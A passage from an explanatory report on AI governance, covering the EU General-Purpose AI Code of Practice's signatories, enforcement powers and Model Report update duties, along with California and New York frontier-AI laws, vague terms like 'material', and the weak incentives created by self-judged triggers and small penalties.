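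The US process-safety rule is the only one of the six that focuses on informing the people directly exposed to the change. The safety chapter of the EU code does not require developers to send an updated Model Report to the hospitals or banks that use a model, and the public receives a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. A business that approved a model based on the first summary might therefore never learn that the developer had rewritten the analysis.

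### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has not accepted the specific grounds and deadlines in Measure 7.6.

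The duties behind the code began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute, it can then request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Under the Act, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No publicly known fine or order concerns an out-of-date Model Report, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly the Commission will interpret words like "materially" and "reasonable" when enforcing the rules. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers are complying, because the powers are new. The AI Office also treats what it receives as confidential, so it could ask a company for an update and receive one without the public finding out.

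### Burden, vague terms and self-judged triggers

While experts were drafting the code, industry critics objected to requiring reviews and reports every six months. They argued that a fixed schedule ignored the actual level of risk and would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. They said developers should update their documents only after a major shift in a model's risks. Regular reviews would indeed take up staff time. If a full round of tests takes four weeks, two rounds a year would occupy a team for eight weeks per model.

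The final code reduces this burden considerably. Developers review their Frameworks every year rather than every six months, reuse whatever is still valid, and can skip many routine Model Report updates. A company that releases a more capable model every four months would seldom have to write a six-month update on its newest one. Medical researchers also found that most updates of reviews left the conclusions unchanged, which supports the critics, but they usually had to search for new evidence to learn this. A short dated statement that the developer had checked each condition and found no change would take little work and be more useful than a complete exemption.

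The state laws have drawn complaints about unclear terms. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's law does not define "material modification", although a developer has only 30 days to publish one. The word "material" also appears throughout the European code. Exact numbers would be clearer but would go out of date sooner. For example, California's law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it requires a state department to consider every year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. Developers could partly address the complaint by publishing their own numbers, which regulators could then compare. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both the code and California's law, includes a section on updating Model Reports that a company could adapt for this purpose.

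The more serious problem is that a developer judges for itself whether it has grounds for an update, and it has an interest in finding none. The code's deadline for updating on new evidence starts only when the developer becomes aware of the grounds, so a company that avoids looking for them could delay both the deadline and the update.

The European Commission's code contains several partial answers. The AI Office can apply the "reasonable grounds" test to the same facts as the developer, so a developer's sincere belief that nothing has changed would not necessarily protect it. Developers also have a duty to monitor, which makes deliberate ignorance itself a breach. A developer normally cannot delay outside evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. It also promises not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, if they meet conditions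 such as not misusing users' data. The code gives weaker protection to employees who report risks to the authorities, listing the absence of retaliation only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture. The manager in charge of monitoring risk should also have no responsibility for developing or selling the product, although a developer may meet this requirement in another way. These protections work only if someone outside the project learns enough to disagree, and neither evaluators nor the AI Office can see everything a company's staff see.

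Penalties could also make companies judge themselves more honestly, but state penalties are small. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* caps New York's penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including violations of a developer's own framework. Illinois has the same limits. A company counts as a large developer only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. If delaying a release by a week would cost more than the fine, the fine alone gives the company little reason to reopen a document.
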